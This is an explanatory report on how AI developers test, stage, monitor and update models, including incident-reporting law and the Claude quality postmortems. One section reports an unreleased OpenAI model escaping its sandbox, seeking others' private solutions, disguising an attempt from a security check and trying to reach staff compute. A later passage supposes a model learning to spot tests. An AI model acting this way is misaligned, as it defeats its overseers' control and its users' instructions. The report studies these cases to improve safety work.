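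Developers can also take more time to test. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, after finding that the model might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks. But OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was days from going public.

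A short schedule weakens manual testing more than automated testing, because a developer can run more automated tests at once on more computers. Suppose 20 testers each hold 30 conversations a day. In four working weeks they hold 12,000, which gives them a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one conversation in 4,000. In one week they hold 3,000, which gives them the same chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one in 1,000.

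Developers need time to respond to test results as much as they need time to run the tests. If results arrive the day before the launch, nobody can investigate an odd result, retrain the model and test it again. Managers must then either delay the launch publicly or hope the problem is minor. Outsiders could judge claims about rushed testing much better if developers published the original test plan, each test's start and end dates, and any tests they dropped.

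### How to run a launch review

At least two people should each be able to block a launch alone, one who oversees the risk of severe misuse and one who oversees how the model treats ordinary users. Neither should report to the person responsible for the launch date. A senior executive may need the power to overrule them, but should have to give written reasons. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch. In its published account, OpenAI does not say who gives that approval or who can overrule it.

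The hardest decision comes when a tester has a vague objection but the measurements look good. Both are evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much weight to give each. Suppose 10% of the company's past updates had a serious behavioural problem, and testers felt that something was off with 60% of those and 15% of the rest. A warning is then four times as likely for a bad update as for a good one, and it raises the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 31%.

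Now suppose the A/B test gives a good result. If it rewards flattery, it might do so for 90% of good updates and 80% of bad ones, so the result lowers the chance only from 31% to 28%. If the test measured the problem directly and passed only 10% of bad updates, the chance would fall to about 5%. So a good result should outweigh a warning only if the test would probably have given a bad result had the warning been right. (The calculation treats the testers' feelings and the test result as independent, given the true quality of the update.)

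At 28%, the company should delay if a bad launch would do more than about three and a half times as much damage as the delay, assuming the extra time is enough to find and fix the problem. That damage has to include harm to users as well as the company's own losses. Delaying a routine update by a week does little damage compared with sending hundreds of millions of people a model that validates delusions.

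Few companies will have good figures for their testers' accuracy at first. They can start to collect them by writing down the following before every launch:

- the exact version of the model and product under review
- the failures that reviewers considered most likely, with the test for each or the reason for not testing it
- complaints from earlier trials and versions, including those from other countries
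- every tester's warning in the tester's own words, with the date and the reply
- any measure that got worse since the previous version, and why the company accepts the decline
- who made the decision, who disagreed, and what each of them expected to happen

After launch, the company should only add to these entries, not edit them. If a failure appears, an investigator can then see whether anyone had described it, whether anyone had tested for it, and who decided to release the system.

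## Releasing in stages and watching what happens

A developer can release a model in stages, usually starting with its own staff, then adding invited testers, then a small share of users, and finally the public. The failures a stage can reveal depend on who takes part, how long it lasts and what the system is allowed to access or change.

### From staff to the public

Employees use a new model all day, often on large and untidy projects, and may give it access to real code and internal services. Their use therefore tends to reveal the mistakes agents make in long tasks. It also exposes technical problems. GitLab makes tools for programmers, and its *Code Suggestions Model Rollout Guide* explains that the extra traffic from staff helps the company find out whether it needs a larger request quota and whether the model's supplier has bugs to fix. But staff use is unlikely to reveal a failure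 that occurs only with teenagers, people in despair or people who have never used a chatbot. A failure at this stage can also harm the company, because the model may be able to reach its internal systems.

Invited testers bring their own software, languages and purposes. Over several weeks they may find, for example, that an agent misreads the way their company names its databases. But they know the product is unfinished and probably check its answers more carefully than the public would, so they are less likely to reveal what happens when people trust a wrong answer. There are also too few of them to find rare failures. If 500 testers each have five conversations a week, they need more than two years to reach the 300,000 conversations needed to reliably find a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

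A canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users, is the first stage to include people who didn't volunteer. The software should keep each person on one version throughout. Otherwise, as MLflow's *Canary Deployment for AI Models* points out, a conversation could switch versions between turns.

A random share of users includes vulnerable people in roughly their true proportion, but it can miss a failure that depends on unusual inputs. The software blog tianpan.co (2026) warns that a 1% release will look safe if the inputs that trigger the failure fall outside it. If a failure occurs only with the unusual record systems of 20 business customers, a random 1% of customers would leave out all 20 82% of the time. The developer can reduce this risk by including some customers of every type. GitLab lets selected customers opt out if they can't switch in time, but the rollout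 then provides no evidence about their systems.

Some failures appear only after general release. Attackers have more reason to study a widely used product, people form new habits around it, and web pages about it can change its answers, as happened with Grok's surname. By then the developer can still limit the harm, but not to a small group of users.

### How large a stage has to be

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 150,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one conversation in 50,000. The totals that Chatterji and colleagues reported imply that ChatGPT's users sent about 26 messages each per week in mid-2025, so five conversations per user per week is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, the number of users multiplied by the number of weeks must come to about 30,000.

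All three stages in the table produce 150,000 conversations, but some are better than others at finding certain kinds of failure. The table's figures depend on the assumption that monitoring recognises every case.

| Stage | Chance of seeing a failure that can affect any user | Chance if it affects only one user in 5,000, in 10% of their conversations | Chance if it can affect any user, but only from their ninth week |
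|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 users for 1 week | 95% | 91% | none |
| 10,000 users for 3 weeks | 95% | 80% | none |
| 2,000 users for 15 weeks | 95% | 33% | 75% |

A short stage with many users is best for finding failures that affect few people, but only a long stage can reveal failures that take weeks to develop. To look for both, a developer can run a broad stage for a week or two and give a smaller group of consenting users new versions several months before everyone else.

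The size of one stage should also limit the size of the next. After 150,000 conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 50,000. At that rate, a stage with ten times as many conversations would contain about 30 failures. If the developer instead went straight to 100 million users holding 500 million conversations a week, the first week would contain about 10,000 failures.

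### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a staged release that the company had stopped at the first step. The unreleased model could work alone for very long periods, and about two months earlier it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored what it did.

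The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, OpenAI told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the task's published instructions said to submit them to a public code repository. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted them to the repository. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model disguised its next attempt and told the user that it was doing so.

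OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. So even limited internal use can have effects that a developer can't reverse.

The public submission happened during an internal evaluation, not in an employee's everyday work, so it is weak evidence that only real use could have revealed the behaviour. A longer test in a better-isolated sandbox might have exposed it before any staff had access.

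OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new evaluations.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions, where its models had been forgetting them.
- It built a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can lead to a result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user.
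- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the model had done.

OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

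OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging but hard to assess, because OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions or incidents. The rerun also used the kinds of incident that had shaped the safeguards, so it provides little evidence about new kinds.

The case for starting small is stronger because OpenAI could withdraw the model without disrupting any customers, and the incidents led it to create tests it had not thought of before.

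### Does monitoring fix the model?

thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing access and for describing the incidents in detail, but objects that the main problem remains. In his view, a monitor catches a model's attempts to get around restrictions without removing its tendency to make them, and smarter models will find more ways to succeed. He doubts that forgotten instructions explain much, because the model put its task above both the instructions and the user's obvious wishes. He also points out that OpenAI did not explain why its earlier system had caught the incident only afterwards. For thezvi, releasing in small steps works if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem, but is dangerous if they only patch one symptom after another.

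OpenAI tried to change the model as well as contain it, and reports that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. But OpenAI did not say how often the model still attempted forbidden actions, which matters most for judging thezvi's objection.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 such attempts a month and the monitor stops 95% of them, so 50 succeed. If a more capable successor makes as many attempts but the monitor stops only 80%, 200 succeed. If training has cut the successor's attempts to 100, only 20 succeed, even with the monitor stopping 80%. Developers should therefore count attempts separately from successes, and widen access only if the number of attempts per session is low enough. They should also keep some of the incident-based tests out of training, as with the measures of harm in an A/B test.

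### What monitoring needs

Developers need graders that check live traffic. If users have 500 million conversations a week, a grader that checks a random 0.1% of them covers 150,000 in about two days. That is enough for a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 50,000 conversations. In those two days, the failure will have occurred in about 3,000 conversations.

A two-day delay is too long for an agent that can delete a database, so the monitor has to work during the session. OpenAI's monitor lets the user decide whether to continue. Users want the task finished and tend to approve nearly every request, so someone else should decide when the alert is among the most serious.

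Graders mostly find the failures someone has told them to look for, so developers also need a channel for reports. It should be open to people who don't use the product, such as someone whose photograph a stranger has altered. The staff who read the reports must know which products and test versions exist, unlike the Microsoft representative who answered the complaints about Sydney. Reports don't reveal the failure rate, because most people never complain. But a single good report can describe a failure well enough for developers to search past traffic and count the cases.

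Finally, someone on duty must have the authority to withdraw a version immediately. GitLab's *AI feature development playbook* recommends automatic alerts for falling performance, unusual patterns and safety concerns. Developers should decide before the launch which alerts will trigger a rollback, so that nobody has to argue about it while the failure continues. They should also keep the old version running, as happens during a canary release, so that they only have to redirect traffic to it. By contrast, restoring the earlier GPT-4o for everyone took OpenAI about 24 hours. Even a fast rollback doesn't restore files the model has deleted or recall messages it has sent.

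### How privacy limits monitoring

Monitoring live use means that software, and sometimes people, read private conversations. The EU's AI Act leaves existing laws on data protection and confidential communications in force, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A duty to watch for incidents therefore doesn't give a developer general permission to read what users write.

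Developers can reduce the intrusion by having automated graders store only counts, letting staff read only flagged conversations with names removed, and deleting those conversations after a fixed time. But if staff read only what the graders flag, they are less likely to notice a failure nobody has described yet.

Letting users opt out of monitoring protects their privacy but can distort the measured failure rate. Suppose 20% of users opt out, and a failure is three times as common in their conversations as in everyone else's. If the developer finds one case per 50,000 monitored conversations, the true rate across all conversations is about one in 36,000.

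Harms that develop slowly are the hardest to monitor without intruding on users' privacy. To see someone become dependent on a chatbot, the developer has to link that person's conversations over months, which reveals far more about them than any single conversation. It is better to recruit volunteers who agree to let researchers follow them over that time, even though they may differ from other users.

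### Learning from people who didn't agree to a trial

OpenAI argues that tests can never fully match real use, so developers also need limited, monitored release. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can also get warnings before failures become catastrophic, an advantage that thezvi accepts. If developers hold back a useful product, the people it would have helped go without it.

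The objection to releasing in stages is that users bear the harm without having agreed to a trial. In medical research, participants normally learn about the risks first, an independent committee reviews the plan, and anyone can withdraw. Chatbot users have accepted terms of service that few people read, and they may not know that the model has changed. Other people who are affected haven't agreed to anything, such as the customers who arrived to collect a car after an agent had deleted PocketOS's database.

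A staged release exposes fewer people to failures than an immediate launch to everyone, so anyone who would accept the launch has little reason to object to the stages. Objecting is reasonable when a developer uses the public to find failures that paid, informed testers could have found. When only real use can reveal the failures, relying on the public is easier to defend if the developer tells people they have a new version, lets them return to the old one, and keeps irreversible actions out of the early stages.

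Whether a staged release is acceptable also depends on how severe the harm is. The 30,000-user stage described above would produce about three cases of the failure. Three absurd answers about eating rocks are acceptable if they help prevent 10,000 a week, but three answers that encourage suicide are not. For harms that serious, the developer should first look for the failure with clinicians and simulated users.

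Medicine has a similar problem. Trials before approval often include no more than a few thousand patients, so a side effect that occurs in one in 50,000 may appear only once the drug is in general use. Doctors, patients and manufacturers then report suspected cases, and the regulator can add a warning or withdraw the drug. But a regulator reviews a drug before it goes on sale, and the drug's composition stays the same, whereas a developer may change a model every few weeks. AI developers have the advantage of knowing from their logs how many conversations took place. Drug regulators often have only a rough idea of how many people took a drug, so they can't easily turn reports into a rate.

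### Incident-reporting duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission says this category covers only the few companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists 2 August 2027 as the compliance deadline for models on the market before August 2025.

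Companies that follow a voluntary EU code of practice must meet specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents. These include sending updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

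| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
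| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

A separate EU reporting duty, in Article 73 of the AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for widespread infringements. It was due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those linked to existing product-safety laws. The regulation doesn't explicitly postpone Article 73, but it does delay the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

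Most of the failures that users noticed first would fall outside California's definition. That definition covers loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, if either causes death or injury, and harm from certain catastrophic events involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An update that makes a model flatter users, or the deletion of a company's database, would not normally qualify. The EU code is broader because it includes serious harm to mental health, but the provider has to know of the harm and have reason to connect it to the model.

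California's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether OpenAI's long-running model met that standard, because it disguised an action from a security check but told the user about it. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Members of the public can submit incident reports too. California exempts developers' reports from its public records law, but from January 2027 it must publish anonymised annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed.

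## Updates after release and changes that users notice first

Launch tests measure a product as it was on the day of testing. Most AI products keep changing after that under the same name, and any change can make the test results out of date.

### What can change under one name

| Part | What a change can do |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Alter any answer, including on subjects the developer didn't mean to affect |
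| System prompt | Make the same model behave differently, as Grok's extra instructions did in July 2025 |
| Default settings | Give most users less reasoning than the tested version had |
| Context handling | Remove something the model needs, such as its own earlier reasoning |
| Serving software and hardware | Make the same weights produce different text |

OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and replaced it on 29 October with a new version of the same name, which gave shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests the new version made more factual errors on all six measures, though still fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100, and its MentalHealthBench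 score fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new MentalHealthBench score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score's was similar, chance would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time.

One name can also cover several versions at once. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August 2026, it kept the July versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI published new safety results for the August versions, but warned that they generally can't be compared directly with scores from earlier reports, because its graders, datasets and policies change too. To measure an update's effect, a developer has to run the old version again with the current graders.

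A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its weights haven't changed. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's answer can therefore depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests in the same batch, even when the model always picks the most likely next piece of text.

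### Three overlapping bugs in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models, and states that the company never lowers quality because of high demand.

On 5 August, Anthropic's software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming feature, a much longer context window. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages usually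 went to the same server as the first.

On 25 August a wrong setting on one type of chip made the software occasionally give a high probability to text that rarely belonged there. Answers to questions in English could include Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September. Willison quotes an earlier status notice, apparently about the same fault, which reported a 56.5-hour decline in Claude Opus 4.1.

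The third bug's history began in December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next piece of text. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different pieces as most likely. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed another fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely pieces, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. Whether the fault appeared depended on the number of requests in a batch, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

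Anthropic's usual checks (benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a canary release) did not reveal the decline that users were reporting. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from a single mistake. For example, a coding agent that makes a syntax error may read the error message, correct itself and pass the test, although a user would have waited longer for the same result.

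Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a seemingly routine change to its servers that day. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The company began fixing the routing on 4 September and had fixed it on every platform by 18 September.

### Three product changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another series of complaints, in March and April 2026. This time the faults were in Claude Code and two related products, and they did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API.

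On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had already detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged the trade worthwhile but underestimated how much users would mind. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April after more complaints.

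On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming the session faster and cheaper. Because of a bug, it deleted the older reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw repetition and odd tool choices.

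The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left and resumed, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. It later gave two models the faulty code to review, with the other code they needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the company already knew which code to submit.

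On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, the company removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It did not say how many questions the evaluation contained or whether 3% meant percentage points. Testing many lines on many evaluations will produce some drops by chance, though a drop that appears in two models is less likely to be chance.

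InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first, which fits the causes Anthropic later named. InfoQ also treats as confirmed a Reddit user's claim that the length instruction remained after 20 April, but one user's successful workaround is weak evidence for it.

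### Why users noticed first

Each fault affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so users described different symptoms and many noticed nothing. In both years, the early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Many Anthropic staff used a version of Claude Code for testing new features that differed from the public one. The company has since promised that more staff will use the exact public version.

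The tests also didn't match how people used the product. Anthropic calls resumed sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. Regular users are also better placed to notice changes, because they give the product similar work every day and can compare its results with last week's.

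A test needs many questions to detect a small decline. Suppose an update lowers the share of correct answers from 70% to 67%. The formula already used for A/B tests gives about 3,760 questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With 500 questions per version, the chance is about one in six.

Asking both versions the same questions and comparing the answers in pairs takes far fewer. Kübler and colleagues, who work at Amazon, recommend McNemar's test, the method described for memory profiles. They report that when a developer only makes a model cheaper or faster to run, typically about 10% of answers switch between right and wrong. If 6.5% get worse and 3.5% get better, the number of questions needed is approximately

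n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870.

If an update switches 30% of the answers, the developer needs about 2,600 questions. Kübler and colleagues also suggest removing questions that hardly ever switch, because they cost money and provide no evidence of a decline. They could cut one large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the useful questions.

Better statistics help less when a fault affects only some requests. For example, a faulty server might lower accuracy from 70% to 50% on the requests it handles, while the developer compares random samples of traffic from before and after the fault.

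| Share of requests that reach the faulty server | Overall accuracy | Answers needed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 69.84% | about 1.3 million |
| 16% | 66.8% | about 3,300 |
| 100% | 50% | about 90 |

The last row also applies to a developer who tests each type of server separately. That developer would need ninety answers from each type, instead of more than a million from the service as a whole.

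### When complaints are false alarms

People also complain when a model hasn't lost any ability. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT. When they asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Some people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

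Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, replied in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. Capability is what a model can do with a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does with a particular one. The study's first version had used only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task. They also criticised the coding test, which failed any answer that contained more than runnable code, so the June version lost marks for adding explanations.

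The accuracy figures above come from a revised version of the study, with 500 primes and 500 composites. The June GPT-4 answered "composite" about 99% of the time, which explains its score of about 50%. But the March version could not have reached 84% by always guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor's result probably differs because they left out every number with a factor below 30, which excludes roughly 95% of the composites in that range, including all the even ones. The March version probably recognised easy composites and guessed on the hard ones.

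Much of the fall came from a change in how the model responded to the instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, and the June version wrote about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore largely right about the cause, but they also say that a change in behaviour can break software or working habits that depended on the old behaviour. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes Zou as saying it is very difficult to tell whether either model is getting better or worse in general.

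Users' standards can change too. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, call a tie, or vote that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 the stronger model kept winning about the same share of the votes that picked a winner, so people had become harder to satisfy but had not changed their view of which model was better.

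The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than those who had arrived in 2023. The data included labels for things like language and difficulty but no prompts, so harder questions could still explain part of the rise. Developers can correct for rising standards by keeping an old version unchanged and having people rate it alongside the new one. When the researchers corrected each model's ratings for the trend in other models' ratings, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

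Complaints are hard to interpret without such a comparison. More than 60% of over 1,200 voters in an Android Authority reader poll said Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months, according to Centrum.cz's *Google má problém*. But the voters chose to take part, and nobody has shown a cause. Gemini can pick a model automatically and may switch paying users to a smaller one when they reach a limit, so two people on the same plan may be rating different models.

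### Failure rates vary within one release

Developers also need to know how much a failure rate normally varies before they treat a rise as a warning. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares changes within each release with changes from one release to the next. At the median across failure types, rates varied more within a release than between adjacent releases. Above the 75th percentile, they varied more between releases, so the largest shifts came with new models.

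OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these releases, so the result doesn't show how much an unchanged product would vary. Chance probably contributed to the variation too. OpenAI sampled about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations over nearly 14 weeks. If it spread them evenly, it sampled about 15,000 a week, and a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average. The measured rate could easily go from zero one week to more than double the true rate the next.

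A single week's rate is a poor baseline. Developers should collect several weeks of measurements and record the date of every change to the prompt, settings and servers, so they can tell ordinary variation from the effect of an update.

### Catching a change early

Companies that build software on a model can often choose a fixed version, or snapshot. This protects them from updates to the weights, but not from server faults like those of August 2025. Model developers also retire old snapshots. AI as Normal Technology reported that in 2023 OpenAI kept them for only a few months.

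Repeated testing of the live service can catch unintended changes. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and some monthly. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. But tests run through the API would have missed all three faults of spring 2026. Tests have to cover every product and every type of server, and some should send questions after an hour's pause in a session.

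A daily test at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changed. If the developer looks only for declines and accepts one false alarm in 1,000 days, the paired test for a three-point fall needs about 1,700 questions instead of 870. The developer could instead run the smaller test daily and repeat it with new questions whenever it signals a decline.

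Anthropic has promised a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout for any change that could make Claude Code less capable. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model after every change to the product's system prompt. Gradual rollout works best if developers release one change at a time, because overlapping changes make it hard to tell which one caused a problem. It also depends on a measurement that can detect a decline, since the canary releases Anthropic was already using in 2025 were not enough on their own.

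Published change notes let users check an update against their own work. During that year's dispute, Willison (2023) said the lack of release notes might be the biggest story, because nobody can build dependable software on a platform that changes without explanation. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 GPT-4o update beforehand, but it published GPT-6 Luna's lower scores on the day of the Luna update. Notes can also lead people to see a decline that isn't there, so developers should still have raters compare versions without knowing which is which.

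### Systems that keep learning after release

Today's models normally keep the same weights between updates, so a developer can test each new version before anyone uses it. If a model's weights changed while people used it, which researchers call continual learning, the developer could no longer test it in the same way. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said in January 2026 that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in the most advanced models, but that users and businesses had strong reasons to want it.

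Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that learns from the suggestions users accept or reject. Security researchers discuss software weaknesses with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Users with good reasons object when it refuses a request, so it gradually learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise formal test questions and be more careful with them than with ordinary users. After six months, the launch evaluation no longer describes how the model behaves, even though nobody attacked the system or decided to change it.

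Continual learning also differs from the memory features in current products because it changes the model's weights. A developer can delete a harmful stored memory, but nobody can yet reliably remove a harmful habit from the weights. New learning can also overwrite old learning, and the model could lose some of its safety training because the same weights hold both that training and its skills.

The Oxford article proposes limits on how far a model may move from its tested state, with automatic re-evaluation if it exceeds them. It also suggests logs of what the model has learned, separate, fixed components for safety behaviour, and continuous monitoring by regulators. According to the article, none of these is fully developed, and a model tested continuously could learn from the tests how to pass them. Another possibility is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still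 intact, but existing methods for studying those mechanisms assume that the model stays the same.

Any limit on how much a model may change should be measured from a fixed older version, here the one tested at launch, as with a series of A/B tests. Suppose the share of dangerous requests that the model refuses falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, and any two versions being compared differ on 10% of their decisions. A paired test would need about 785,000 requests to detect one day's change, but only about 870 to detect the three-point fall after 30 days.

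A developer could also let a copy of the model learn, then freeze it and test it before users get it. That would turn continual learning back into a series of small releases and delay each update somewhat. It would be much harder if the model learned separately from each customer, because the developer would have to test a different model for each one.
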